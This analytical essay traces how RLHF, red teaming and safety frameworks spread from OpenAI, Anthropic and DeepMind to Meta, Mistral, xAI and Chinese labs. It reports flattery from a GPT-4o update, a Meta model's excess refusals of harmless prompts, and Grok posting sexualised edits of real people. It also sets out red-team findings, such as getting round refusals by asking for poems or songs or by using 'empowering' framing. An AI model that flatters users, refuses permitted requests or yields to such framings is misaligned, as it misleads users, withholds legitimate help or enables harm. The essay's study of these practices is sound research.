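In February 2023 Microsoft launched a chatbot in its Bing search engine. Within days it had threatened some users and declared love to a journalist, and Microsoft limited conversations to five turns. The chatbot sometimes called itself Sydney, after an internal code name. The essayist Gwern Branwen suggested that Microsoft had taken an early copy of GPT-4 and hurriedly fine-tuned it on sample dialogues because OpenAI wouldn't share its human-feedback data. Willison, in *I've been thinking how Sydney can be so different from ChatGPT*, shared this as speculation that matched some of his own suspicions.

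Habryka took this as new evidence. He argued that if Gwern was right, Microsoft had tried supervised training, the next best method after RLHF, and got a product that was "economically unviable". He predicted that Microsoft would have to turn to RLHF. Another participant replied that Microsoft had done the supervised training badly, since Sydney often repeated itself, while text-davinci-002 and Google's LaMDA didn't, even though they also lacked RLHF. Habryka conceded that poor data was a plausible explanation but offered to bet against it.

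Microsoft later confirmed part of the guess. Jordi Ribas, who led its search and AI work, wrote that OpenAI had shown the company a model much more powerful than GPT-3.5 in the summer of 2022, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft shares the secret sauce behind its Prometheus model*. In March 2023 Microsoft announced that the model was an early version of GPT-4. Microsoft didn't say whether the February chatbot had gone through RLHF. Sarah Bird, its head of responsible-AI engineering, described fine-tuning with OpenAI, simulated hostile conversations and classifiers that labelled bad answers. Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Bing, wrote on 1 March that its new chat modes used "differently fine-tuned and RLHFed models". So Bing was using RLHF within a month of the launch, and may have been from the start. In June the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft against launching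 without more training.

The claim that Bing lacked RLHF therefore remains a guess, though a fairly good one. Even if it is correct, Bing differed from ChatGPT in other ways, such as feeding live search results into the conversation, including articles about its own misbehaviour. The case also supports Christiano's argument as much as Habryka's. If a chatbot without RLHF embarrasses a company so badly that it has to fix the chatbot within weeks, then companies had a strong motive to find RLHF or something like it. Habryka's argument requires that RLHF was valuable enough to change the industry, but obscure enough that companies with that motive would have missed it.

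### When the comparison labs adopted it

The table gives the earliest known use of preference training at each comparison lab, and the number of calendar months to that use from InstructGPT (January 2022) and from ChatGPT (November 2022). InstructGPT showed that preference training improved a commercial model, and ChatGPT showed that there was public demand for such a model.

| Developer | Earliest known use | Method | Months after InstructGPT | Months after ChatGPT |
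|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu | ChatGLM-6B, March 2023 | RLHF, with few details at the time | 14 | 4 |
| Meta | Llama 2-Chat, July 2023 | Reward models, best-answer selection and PPO | 18 | 8 |
| Alibaba | Qwen-Chat report, September 2023 | Reward model and PPO | 20 | 10 |
| xAI | Grok-1, November 2023 | Feedback from people and an earlier model; algorithm undisclosed | 22 | 12 |
| Mistral | Mixtral 8x7B Instruct, December 2023 | DPO | 23 | 13 |
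| DeepSeek | DeepSeek LLM report, January 2024 | DPO | 24 | 14 |

Meta's effort was by far the best documented. Meta collected more than 1.4 million comparisons from its own raters, in weekly batches so that the raters always judged recent versions of the model. It trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety. For most of the project, its engineers sampled several answers to each prompt, kept the one with the highest reward and fine-tuned the model on it. They added PPO at the end. Red teaming provided more material for the safety training.

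The Llama 2 paper also reports that many of its researchers at first preferred supervised training on written examples, and that reinforcement learning had seemed somewhat obscure to people who worked on language. They changed their minds when it proved effective for its cost. If they had followed their initial preference, they would have spent the money on written examples. This is some of the best evidence that the adoption of reinforcement learning was not inevitable, because it comes from a rich lab with no early safety team, a year and a half after InstructGPT.

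Mistral largely did what Christiano's argument predicts. It made its first instruction model, in September 2023, by fine-tuning Mistral 7B on public instruction data, with no preference training and no moderation mechanism. Three months later it trained Mixtral with DPO, a Stanford method that had made preference training easier. DeepSeek took the same route. The dates for all the labs are upper limits on the lag, since a company can use a method before reporting it. Alibaba, for instance, showed Tongyi Qianwen five months before it published a training recipe.

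### Meta's earlier work on feedback

Meta's AI research lab, FAIR, was already studying how chatbots could learn from conversation before the backflip paper appeared. *Dialogue Learning with Human-in-the-Loop*, published in November 2016 by Jiwei Li, Jason Weston and colleagues, described a question-answering system that improved from a teacher's responses. Some responses were numerical rewards, used for reinforcement learning, and others were ordinary sentences. The experiments used simulated teachers and then paid workers. In a 2019 project with Stanford, a chatbot estimated how satisfied its partner was. When satisfaction seemed low, it asked what it should have said and trained on the reply. In August 2022 Meta put BlenderBot 3 online for the American public, collected ratings from users, and compared several ways of training on them.

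FAIR's work was close to independent invention, which would show that training on human feedback was coming anyway. Its first paper predates the OpenAI and DeepMind work by seven months, and was meant to improve dialogue systems rather than to control advanced AI. Natasha Jaques and colleagues, at MIT and Google, also trained chatbots on signs of users' approval in 2019. So without any early safety teams, companies would very probably still have trained chatbots on human feedback of some kind.

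FAIR didn't, however, develop RLHF as the industry now uses it. It hadn't trained a general reward model on comparisons or used one to tune a large model for every sort of request. Meta also didn't apply its feedback research to OPT or the first LLaMA, though it had the staff and the models. The dialogue researchers had a method for improving a chatbot, while OpenAI's safety team was looking for a general way to make models do what people want. That broader aim may explain why OpenAI's team kept going until the method worked across tasks.

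### What the commercial motive explains

OpenAI published its first work on RLHF for language models in 2019. For more than three years afterward, no comparison lab is known to have trained a model this way, and then all six did so within 14 months of ChatGPT's release. Commercial imitation explains this timing much better than a sudden interest in alignment. Because the six adoptions share that cause, they count for little more than one observation (Galton's problem), and they can't show when the industry would have had its first success without OpenAI.

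The safety motive behind RLHF doesn't determine what raters reward. Meta paid for separate safety judgements, while Mistral released an instruction model without any. A company that only wants satisfied users can use the same procedure to make a model more flattering. OpenAI did this by accident with an update to GPT-4o, which it withdrew in April 2025. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had limited flattery. Christiano himself had warned against treating progress in RLHF as progress in alignment. The early safety teams therefore influenced a general tool, which companies use only partly for safety work.

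### Preference training in 2025 and 2026

In mid-2023, *Open problems and fundamental limitations of RLHF* described reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) as the central method for fine-tuning the most advanced language models. It has since become one of several training stages. For R1 (January 2025), DeepSeek mostly used reinforcement learning with rewards that a program could check, such as the right answer to a maths problem or code that passed its tests. It still used preference reward models near the end, to make the answers helpful and harmless. Alibaba and Zhipu also combined checkable rewards with reward models based on human preferences for their 2025 models, Qwen3 and GLM-4.5, and xAI lists human feedback alongside verifiable rewards and grading by other models.

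Human judgement has also become more indirect. In 2022, Anthropic began replacing people's ratings of harmfulness with ratings from a model guided by written principles. For general requests, DeepSeek-V3.2 (December 2025) learned from a model that graded each answer against a rubric for that prompt. Mistral's January 2026 report on its Ministral 3 models describes an online form of DPO in which a reward model ranks new pairs of answers during training. Developers of the strongest closed models publish much less about their methods, so it is hard to say how many human comparisons those models still need.

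## Testing for harmful content

Training on human feedback corrects only the bad answers that somebody has noticed. To find more bad answers, developers test their models before release, often by red teaming. The comparison labs began this testing at different times and under different pressures, so it is more informative than RLHF, which all six adopted soon after ChatGPT.

### Dialogue safety at Facebook

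In March 2016 Microsoft launched a chatbot called Tay on Twitter and withdrew it in less than a day, after users provoked it into posting racist and sexist messages. Facebook's research lab, FAIR, later published two papers on making chatbots harder to provoke, and both cite Tay as a warning.

*Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (Dinan, Humeau and colleagues, 2019) takes its method from work on writing secure software. The researchers first trained a classifier on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages to label messages as safe or offensive. Crowdworkers then tried to write messages that they considered offensive but that the classifier labelled safe. The researchers retrained the classifier on 1,000 of these messages, and went through this cycle three times. Workers could earn up to five points a round, and their average score fell from 4.56 to 2.56 and then to 1.6. From the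 second round, workers had to fool both the original classifier and the newest one, but this made little difference because the original caught almost nothing that the newest had missed.

FAIR also collected 3,000 offensive messages from workers who were not trying to fool a classifier. In a sample of 100 of these, 13 per cent contained profanity, compared with none of the messages from the first adversarial round, which relied more on negation and figures of speech. On a 100-point scale that counts both missed insults and false alarms, a classifier trained on the non-adversarial messages scored 41.8 on the adversarial ones, while one trained on adversarial messages scored 67.6. Context can also make a harmless message harmful, as when "Yes, you should definitely do it!" answers somebody who has asked whether to hurt themselves. When the crowdworkers could reply within a conversation, their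 average score rose again, to 2.89.

A year later, FAIR moved from detecting offensive messages to provoking chatbots into writing them. For *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (2020), Xu, Ju and colleagues collected 5,784 long conversations between crowdworkers and several chatbots. In each one, the worker tried to goad the chatbot into saying something unsafe and marked each reply for safety. Workers got more unsafe replies once their instructions suggested open questions about sensitive topics instead of swearing, which existing classifiers already caught. They also got more unsafe replies later in a conversation, apparently because they had found that chatbot's weaknesses.

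Three people then judged how each chatbot replied in 180 conversations that the researchers had kept out of training. FAIR's own chatbot gave safe replies 55 per cent of the time and OpenAI's GPT-2 59.4 per cent. Xu and colleagues added a classifier that made FAIR's chatbot change the subject whenever a message looked unsafe, which raised its rate of safe replies to 87.2 per cent. Training the classifier on the adversarial conversations as well raised the rate to 94.4 per cent, and people found the chatbot about as engaging as before. That last result is somewhat inflated, because the test conversations came from the same exercise as the training data. The researchers also pointed out that anyone who downloads an open model can remove a separate classifier, so they tried to train safe replies into the chatbot itself. This mattered a good deal once Meta began publishing the weights of large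 models.

FAIR had practical reasons for this work. Xu and colleagues cite a study in which people swore almost 30 times as much at a chatbot as at another person, and others suggesting that one human-chatbot conversation in ten may contain unprovoked abuse. They also report that Amazon's team for the Alexa Prize, a university chatbot competition, had been flagging profane, sexual, racist and violent replies since 2017. Microsoft and Amazon had no early safety teams in the sense used here, but both had released chatbots to the public and had to deal with how people treated them.

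Testing for harmful content is close to the ideal case of independent invention. FAIR's first paper on it came out a year and a half before Anthropic existed, and its methods came from computer security and the detection of online abuse. When DeepMind published its first paper on red teaming language models, in February 2022, its researchers used FAIR's adversarial conversations to train the classifier that judged the answers. Some of the spillover on this practice therefore ran from FAIR, a comparison lab, to DeepMind, which had an early safety team.

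The testing FAIR invented was narrower than red teaming is now. Its researchers wanted chatbots to avoid offensive language and a few delicate subjects, such as politics and medical advice, and they treated safety mostly as sorting messages into acceptable and unacceptable ones. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), a study based on interviews with testers, found that those who came from language processing still saw red teaming as a familiar classification task. Some interviewees also said that people became concerned about AI safety with the release of ChatGPT, which came three years after FAIR's first paper.

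### From Galactica to Llama 2

Meta had a scandal of its own despite FAIR's methods. In November 2022 it put Galactica online, a language model trained on scientific papers and meant to summarise research and draft articles. Users soon got it to write fluent nonsense with invented references, including an article on the benefits of eating crushed glass. Meta took the demonstration down after three days. It had run standard tests for toxicity and stereotypes, but these don't measure whether what a model writes is true.

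Meta was more cautious with LLaMA in February 2023 and gave the weights only to researchers who applied for them. Within about a week, somebody had posted them on the message board 4chan. On 6 June, the US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Mark Zuckerberg to ask how Meta had assessed the risks before releasing the model. They judged LLaMA against OpenAI's ChatGPT, complaining that LLaMA would write a note from a scammer posing as someone's son and asking for money, whereas ChatGPT refused.

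Six weeks later Meta published Llama 2, whose chat version had gone through far more extensive testing than FAIR's. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that more than 350 people took part, including employees, contractors and people from outside firms. OpenAI had used more than 50 outside experts for GPT-4 that spring. Meta's testers included specialists in election fraud, social-media misinformation and civil rights, all areas where companies that run social networks face problems. The testers tried to get the model to help with crimes, human trafficking and drugs, and to produce sexual content and unqualified medical or financial advice. Some also tested whether the model could help produce weapons, and Meta called those findings marginal.

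Testers could often get round a refusal by asking for a song or a poem, or by wrapping a harmful request in positive, empowering language. Some early versions would call a request inappropriate and then carry it out anyway. Meta used the recorded conversations to fine-tune the model and to train the reward models for its RLHF. It measured progress by counting how many prompts an expert could write in an hour that drew a forbidden answer. For the smallest model, this number fell from 1.8 to 0.45 over several rounds. On average, each new version also resisted 90 per cent of the attacks that had worked in earlier exercises.

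These figures come from Meta's own testers and content rules. They show that the model improved between versions, but not that it is safe against someone who spends a week trying to break it. Training with more safety data also made the model refuse more harmless requests. Such refusals were rare for ordinary prompts, at about 0.05 per cent, but much more common for prompts with alarming words, such as a request for a recipe for "Christmas Crack", a sweet.

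The senators' letter can't have prompted this work, because Meta ran the rounds of red teaming over several months and the letter arrived only six weeks before the release. The leak in March and Galactica may have contributed. Meta was also preparing to let other companies use Llama 2 commercially, and those companies would want a model that didn't embarrass them.

Meta invented adversarial testing of chatbots largely by itself, but by the time it tested a major product, it was also borrowing from labs with early safety teams. *Llama 2* describes proactive testing as something developers had already done for other language models. One of its safety methods, context distillation, came from a 2021 Anthropic paper. In this method, developers put an instruction such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant" in front of a hostile prompt, collect the safer answer, and train the model to give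 that answer without the instruction.

### Mistral's unmoderated model

Two months after Llama 2, Mistral released its first model, Mistral 7B, by posting a link on Twitter that let anyone download the weights. Mistral said nothing about safety. Paul Röttger, an AI safety researcher, asked the model a list of harmful questions and published 178 questions and answers. The answers included an explanation of how to kill one's wife and a discussion of the benefits of ethnic cleansing. According to 404 Media's *$260 Million AI Company Releases Undeletable Chatbot*, Röttger's main complaint was that Mistral had either run no safety evaluations or not disclosed them, while presenting its model as an alternative to Llama 2. The model refused some requests for violence but answered others that were very similar.

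Mistral AI's *Mistral 7B* (2023), the release announcement, now states that the chat version has no moderation mechanism and that the company looks forward to working with "the community" on guardrails. 404 Media compared archived copies of the page and found that Mistral had added this passage only after Röttger's criticism, so the disclosure, at least, was a response to pressure.

Mistral left out the safeguards deliberately. "It was not a mistake," Arthur Mensch, one of its founders, told a conference a week after the release, according to Sifted's *It is up to developers — not builders — to make AI safe* (2023). He compared a language model to a programming language, which people can also use to write malware, and said that application makers are responsible for distributing their applications safely. The cloud companies in Manheim's scenario take a similar view. But Mensch added that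 companies like his should supply tools for keeping models within limits, and Mistral began to do so within weeks.

Mistral's first tool was an optional paragraph of instructions, an idea based on Llama 2. *Mistral 7B* (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2023), the technical paper on the model, recommends using it to tell the model to avoid "harmful, unethical, prejudiced, or negative content". With these instructions, the model declined all 175 unsafe prompts in the paper's test, but its score on a common ten-point test of chat quality fell from 6.84 to 6.58. With Llama 2's instructions instead, Mistral's model scored 6.38. The paper also reports that Llama 2, with its own instructions, refused to explain how to "kill" (stop) a running Linux process, whereas Mistral's model answered correctly.

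A perfect score on 175 prompts is little evidence of how the model would respond to people who try harder to get harmful content, and Jiang and colleagues don't report any attempts to get round the instruction. Anyone running the model could also leave it out. The paper is still useful as evidence about motives, because it treats safety as a product feature. It discusses guardrails as something that "front-facing applications" need and presents a smaller loss of quality as an advantage over a rival.

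Mistral's later tools follow the same approach. Its chatbot, Le Chat, came out in February 2024 with an adjustable moderation system that warned users about sensitive content. In November 2024 the company began offering the classifier behind it to other businesses. Mistral AI's *Mistral Moderation API* (2024) lists nine categories of content and mentions growing enthusiasm for such tools in industry and research, as well as work with customers to build them. No regulator is known to have demanded the tools, and the only known evidence of who asked for them is this account from the company selling them.

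Mistral AI's *Moderation & Guardrailing* describes a newer version of its classifier that also detects attempts to get round a model's rules. Customers still decide how strict it is by setting a threshold for each category or switching the category off. The guardrails built into requests check only what the user writes, not what the model answers. By Mistral AI's own figures, the classifier missed between 1 and 30 per cent of offending text, depending on the category, and 10 to 20 per cent of its warnings were wrong. In August 2026 the company introduced Shieldstral, an open-weights classifier for text and images. According to Mistral AI's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026), a business writes its own rule as a yes-or-no question instead of choosing from fixed categories.

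Mistral's history suggests that a commercial developer will add basic guardrails when its customers need them, but it is weaker evidence about a world without early safety teams. Mistral 7B would explain how to make a bomb, and critics noticed this partly because ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Meta's Llama all refused, as Sifted pointed out. If no chatbot had refused such requests, Mistral 7B's behaviour might have seemed normal.

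### China's question banks

Chinese developers had less choice. In July 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, and six other agencies issued Interim Measures for generative AI, which took effect that August. Generated content must uphold "core socialist values" and must not incite people to overthrow the state or undermine national unity. A service that can influence public opinion has to pass a security assessment and register with the regulator before it opens to the public. Alibaba showed its chatbot Tongyi Qianwen in April but didn't open it to everyone until September. The measures apply to services offered to the public in China, so they don't cover research inside a company.

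A technical document from February 2024 turned these principles into a test. A developer must keep a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks. It tests the model on at least 1,000 of them, drawn at random, and at least 90 per cent of the answers must be acceptable. The developer also needs two smaller banks of at least 500 questions each. The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of a sample from one bank, and no more than 5 per cent of a sample from the other, which contains legitimate questions on subjects such as Chinese history, culture and the political system. A model can therefore fail the Chinese test by being overcautious as well as by being permissive. Meta had measured overcaution with its borderline prompts.

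A national standard on the same subject took effect on 1 November 2025. According to the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and propaganda, the standard has the same 31 risks and minimum of 2,000 questions, and requires developers to update the questions at least once a month. Meta's testers would recognise some of the risks, but the list begins with violations of core socialist values. One of the bodies behind the standard helped write a set of sample questions that shows how broadly developers may interpret these violations. The set classifies advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power and Taiwan's democratisation as a danger to national unity.

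The China Media Project tested models from Zhipu, Alibaba and DeepSeek by asking, in English, for exchange programmes that preserve Uyghur culture. Zhipu's and DeepSeek's models named no programmes and described the government's efforts to protect minority cultures. Alibaba's suggested some and praised official initiatives. The researchers reached DeepSeek's model through an outside provider rather than DeepSeek's own website, which suggests that training, and not only a filter on the company's service, shaped the answer. One question to each model is a very small test, but it illustrates how labs can share a practice and use it for different purposes. The political content rules can be explained without any influence from safety researchers at OpenAI.

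Chinese companies also played some part in setting these norms. In December 2024, 17 of them, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, signed a pledge on AI safety that mentioned red teaming. According to the China Media Project, ten of the 17 contributed to the national standard, so they helped to write rules that they would have had to follow anyway. The timing of the rules was partly due to OpenAI, since the regulator published its first draft of the Interim Measures less than five months after ChatGPT appeared. But the regulator had already issued rules on synthetic text, images and video in November 2022, a few days before ChatGPT's release. Chinese developers would probably have had to test for forbidden content even if no lab had had an early safety team, though perhaps somewhat later.

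A fixed set of questions also differs from the red teaming done by FAIR's crowdworkers and Meta's 350 testers, who adapted to the model they were testing and looked for failures that nobody had listed.

### CAICT's tests

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry, runs more varied tests. In July 2025 it published evaluations of 15 models, of which nine were from Alibaba's Qwen series, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026), an issue of Jeffrey Ding's ChinAI newsletter, gives the results by risk class.

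| Risk class | Models | Share of the 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Controllable | 1 | 7% |
| Low | 3 | 20% |
| Medium | 9 | 60% |
| High | 2 | 13% |

These tests covered models that write code, so they examined only part of the developers' safety work. CAICT kept most of its results anonymous, so an outsider can't tell which company made the two high-risk models. The group included no model from OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic, so the figures don't measure the gap between those labs and Chinese developers. Still, a state-backed tester was willing to report that 11 of 15 leading Chinese models carried a medium or high risk.

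CAICT and the financial-technology company Ant Group also tested DeepSeek's R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. They found sensitive material in 6 per cent of these reasoning passages, which CAICT called a new type of content risk. Another Chinese reasoning model, which CAICT didn't name, produced harmful output three times as often when testers tried to induce it. In 2026 CAICT invited companies to register their models for a new round and promised them certificates. If a certificate helps to sell a model, companies have a commercial incentive to take part, even though a government institute issues it.

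### Reviewers and DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 with a technical report that contained no separate safety evaluation. In February it submitted a version of the report to *Nature*, which published the paper that September after review by eight referees. R1 was the first widely used large language model to go through peer review at a major journal. According to a *Nature* editorial, reviewers pointed out the lack of information on safety tests, and DeepSeek added a section in response on how it evaluated R1 and compared it with rival models.

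So the reviewers prompted DeepSeek to publish the evaluation. It is less clear whether they also prompted the testing, because Chinese rules already required DeepSeek to check its chatbot's answers, and the company could have had unpublished results. But DeepSeek must have run some of the tests after submitting the paper, because the comparison includes Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released after the submission.

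DeepSeek judged R1 to be moderately safe on its own, comparable to OpenAI's GPT-4o, and safer with the company's filtering system running. People who download the weights don't get that system. DeepSeek also reported that attempts to get round the model's rules made its answers much less safe. It used the evaluation to answer a request from academics. One of the public test sets came from the nearly 39,000 attacks that Anthropic, a lab with an early safety team, had collected from crowdworkers and released in 2022.

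Peer review is a mild form of pressure, since DeepSeek could have withdrawn the paper and lost only the prestige of publishing in *Nature*. DeepSeek had also published R1's weights eight months earlier, too late for the review to affect the model's release, though it could still improve what people knew about the model.

### Grok's image edits

xAI limited its image tools only after the harm had become public. In August 2025 it had added a "spicy" mode for sexual content to its image and video generator. At the end of December it made it easy for users of X to edit pictures that other people had posted, simply by asking the chatbot Grok in a reply. Many users asked it to undress women in the pictures, and in some cases children, and Grok posted the results where anyone could see them.

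Governments reacted within days. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened a formal investigation into X on 12 January 2026, and California's attorney general announced one into xAI on 14 January. The European Commission opened its own on 26 January. On 9 January the company restricted Grok's image generation on X to paying users. The British government objected that this merely made creating unlawful images a premium service. On 14 January X announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing.

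The dates leave little doubt that outside pressure caused the changes, although commercial fears may have contributed, since campaigners and some US senators were urging Apple and Google to remove the apps from their stores. Officials relied mainly on laws about intimate images, child sexual abuse material and online platforms, which they could have done even if no AI company had ever had a safety team. The pressure led xAI to restrict what Grok could do rather than start a testing programme. Millions of people had already seen the behaviour, so xAI didn't need a red team to find it.

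### Independent, commercial or compelled

The table gives the most likely main cause of each step. Most of the steps had more than one.

| Step | Date | Immediate background | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAIR's adversarial messages and conversations | 2019–2020 | Tay; abuse of chatbots and public forums | Independent research |
| Llama 2's red teaming | 2023 | Galactica; the LLaMA leak; rivals' testing | Commercial, with some imitation |
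| Mistral's guardrail prompt | October 2023 | Public criticism; needs of application makers | Commercial |
| Mistral's moderation tools | 2024–2026 | Business customers | Commercial |
| Chinese question banks | 2023–2025 | Registration with the regulator | Compelled |
| DeepSeek-R1's published evaluation | September 2025 | Requests from *Nature*'s reviewers | Outside pressure, without legal force |
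| xAI's limits on image edits | January 2026 | Public harm; investigations in several countries | Compelled |

The evidence that labs would have adopted the practice anyway is stronger for harmful-content testing than for RLHF. Without early safety teams, Meta would still have had Tay as a warning, Mistral's customers would still have wanted chatbots that didn't insult people, and the Chinese government would still have censored political content. In the notation used earlier, Y(0,0) for this practice is probably well above zero, so the early teams can account for only part of the testing at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

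The early safety teams probably had more influence on how strict the practice became. By 2023 people expected a chatbot to refuse requests for a bomb recipe or a scam letter because ChatGPT refused them, largely as a result of RLHF. Within a year of ChatGPT's release, senators had criticized Meta and journalists had criticized Mistral for falling short of that expectation. Some standard of this kind would have emerged after enough scandals. But FAIR had working methods for adversarial testing in 2020, and Meta still released LLaMA in 2023 without that kind of testing. This suggests that having the methods was not enough until a rival product had shown the public what to expect.

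## Dangerous-capability tests and published safety frameworks

Meta and Microsoft learned how chatbots could go wrong from ones that had already misbehaved. Dangerous-capability evaluations mostly concern harms that haven't happened yet, such as a biological attack planned with a model's help. Few customers ask for these tests, and a company that runs them may find that it shouldn't release its product. A purely commercial industry would therefore have had less reason to invent them than to invent tests for insults and bomb recipes.

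### What a framework contains

In 2023 METR, a non-profit that tests models for dangerous capabilities, proposed that developers decide in advance which test results would make them act. Under this proposal, a developer describes a threat model, meaning a plausible way an AI model could lead to severe harm. It then picks a capability threshold for that threat, tests for it at set times, and states which safeguards it will need if a model reaches the threshold.

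Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the "High" threshold for biological and chemical risk if it gives someone with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat. OpenAI promises not to deploy such a model until its safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. A model reaches "Critical" if, for instance, it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI promises to have safeguards in place for these models even during development.

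METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve published frameworks and identifies nine common components. These include capability thresholds, security for the model's weights, safeguards on deployment, conditions for halting deployment, and conditions for halting development. Most developers also state when they will test, who will check their compliance, and how they will revise the policy. The ninth component is capability elicitation, which means testing a model at full strength. A model that refuses to discuss viruses will do badly on a virology test even if it is capable of answering the questions, so testers may need a version without refusals and with the tools an attacker would use.

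METR checked AI companies' published safety frameworks for nine components. The frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all nine. xAI's had six, and lacked conditions for halting development, a commitment to capability elicitation and a testing schedule. METR recorded only whether each component was present, so a vague promise counted as much as a precise one.

### When each lab published

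The table counts calendar months from September 2023, when Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first framework of this kind. For the labs without a framework, the count stops in June 2026, when the Future of Life Institute finished collecting evidence for its latest index.

| Developer | First published framework | Months after Anthropic's | Latest version or other pledges |
|---|---|---|---|
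| Anthropic | September 2023 | 0 | Version 3.2, April 2026 |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | 3 | Version 2, April 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | 8 | Version 3.1, April 2026 |
| Meta | 3 February 2025 | 17 | Version 2, April 2026 |
| xAI | Draft, February 2025; full version, 20 August 2025 | 17; 23 | No later version by June 2026 |
| Mistral | None | At least 33 | Signed the Seoul commitments |
| Zhipu / Z.ai | None | At least 33 | Signed the Seoul commitments and a Chinese pledge |
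| Alibaba | None | At least 33 | Signed the Chinese pledge |
| DeepSeek | None | At least 33 | Signed the Chinese pledge |

Mistral, Zhipu, Alibaba and DeepSeek are what statisticians call censored cases, because their lags have not ended and may never end. Without them, the average lag for the comparison labs would be 20 months, based only on Meta and xAI's full version. With all six labs, the average is unknown, but the median is at least 33 months because four of them had already waited that long.

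A lab without a published safety framework may still test its models or have an internal policy. As explained earlier, non-adoption can limit how much influence the early safety teams could have had, but here that limit applies mainly to their influence on publishing a framework.

Meta began testing for dangerous capabilities well before it published a safety framework, so the distinction between the two matters. In March 2023 OpenAI's report on GPT-4 described tests of whether the model could copy itself and acquire resources. Researchers at Christiano's non-profit, the Alignment Research Center, ran the tests, and their group later became METR. Nine months after OpenAI's report, in December 2023, Meta released CyberSecEval, its first set of tests for cybersecurity risks. In April 2024, 13 months after the report, Meta's documentation for Llama 3 described the company's first known uplift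 test, in which outside experts examined whether the model gave people more help towards chemical or biological weapons than a web search would.

The Seoul commitments can't explain either step, because both steps came first. But in July 2023 Meta and other American companies had promised the White House that they would test for biological and cyber risks. Meta's tests are therefore poor evidence of what it would have done if left alone.

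Outsiders can see much less at the other comparison labs. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute complained in 2026 that xAI had published no data on whether its models could automate AI research and had done little to bring out their full capabilities. They found little or nothing to assess from Mistral, Zhipu, Alibaba and DeepSeek. None of the nine companies, including the leaders, had run a human uplift trial on the flagship model that the Institute examined, although such a trial is the most direct way to find out whether a model helps a would-be attacker.

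### The Seoul commitments

On 21 May 2024, during a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Under the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company would publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next summit, in France. The framework would set thresholds at which a risk became intolerable and explain how the company had chosen them. If safeguards could not keep a model's risks below the thresholds, the company would not develop or deploy it.

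The commitments were voluntary, with no penalty for breaking them. They covered only models at least as capable as the most advanced ones, so a company that considered itself a little behind could argue that it had nothing to report.

All three labs with early safety teams signed, with Google signing for DeepMind. Among the comparison labs, Meta, Mistral, xAI and Zhipu signed, but Alibaba and DeepSeek did not. By 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened, the UK government had added four more companies to its list of signatories, Magic and NVIDIA from the United States and 01.AI and MiniMax from China.

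Meta published its framework a week before the summit. Amazon, Cohere, G42 and Microsoft published theirs in the following days, and xAI released a draft at about the same time. Half of the twelve frameworks that METR counted in December 2025 thus appeared in just over a week, almost nine months after the companies had promised them. The deadline is by far the best explanation for this timing. xAI barely complied, since it released only a draft and took six months to produce the revised version it had promised within three.

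The summits affected the leaders' timing too. Google DeepMind published its framework on 17 May 2024, four days before the Seoul announcement. Anthropic had published its policy about six weeks before the first summit, at Bletchley Park in England, and OpenAI published its framework about six weeks after that summit. All three labs published before any of them had signed a joint promise to do so. Imitation and commercial interest didn't produce a framework at any of the six comparison labs in the eight months between Anthropic's policy and Seoul, even though they had examples to follow.

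By the end of 2025, twelve of the 20 signatories had published a framework. These included all three labs with early teams and nine of the other 17 companies. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an online list of these documents, named Mistral, Zhipu, 01.AI, MiniMax, Inflection AI and the Technology Innovation Institute among those that had not. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI on its devices, but METR counted neither as a framework for severe risks. So a public promise with a deadline led about half of the companies without an early team to publish a framework. Officials had several labs' frameworks to draw on when they wrote the promise, so its effect may partly reflect the early teams' influence.

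### Meta's first framework

Meta (2025) built its Frontier AI Framework around six catastrophic outcomes. Three concern cybersecurity:

- a fully automated break-in at a large company that follows the best security practices
- the automated discovery and use of serious software flaws before defenders can find and fix them
- fraud on a large scale, such as long-running scams in which the model grooms its victims

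The other three concern chemical and biological weapons. In the first, people with low or moderate skills get known weapons of medium impact. In the second, skilled groups get biological weapons as harmful as the worst known agents. The third is the development of high-impact biological weapons with new capabilities.

For each outcome, Meta describes one or more threat scenarios, which are essential steps towards it, and the capabilities a model would need to carry them out. Meta first tests for these capabilities. If a model performs well enough on all of them, Meta then tests whether it could carry out the scenario itself. Meta uses the results to place the model at one of three levels. It may release a "moderate" model. A "high" model gives significant uplift towards a scenario, and Meta keeps it inside the company until safeguards reduce the risk. A "critical" model would "uniquely enable"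 a scenario, and Meta stops development if it can't reduce the risk.

Meta defines "uniquely" to mean that the scenario would not occur without this particular model. Suppose two companies develop equally capable models, either of which could guide a small group through producing a dangerous virus. If the first company's model is already available for download, the group doesn't need the second, so the second doesn't meet the definition. Read literally, the definition would let the second company continue because the first had already released a dangerous model.

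The "high" level should cover such a model, but it has a similar weakness, because Meta measures uplift against people who have textbooks, the internet and existing AI models. If 5 per cent of untrained teams completed a laboratory task with textbooks alone, 30 per cent with existing AI models and 35 per cent with Meta's new one, Meta would record an uplift of five percentage points. Measured against the teams without AI, the uplift would be 30 points. OpenAI avoids this problem by comparing its models with the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind by comparing its models with a world without generative AI.

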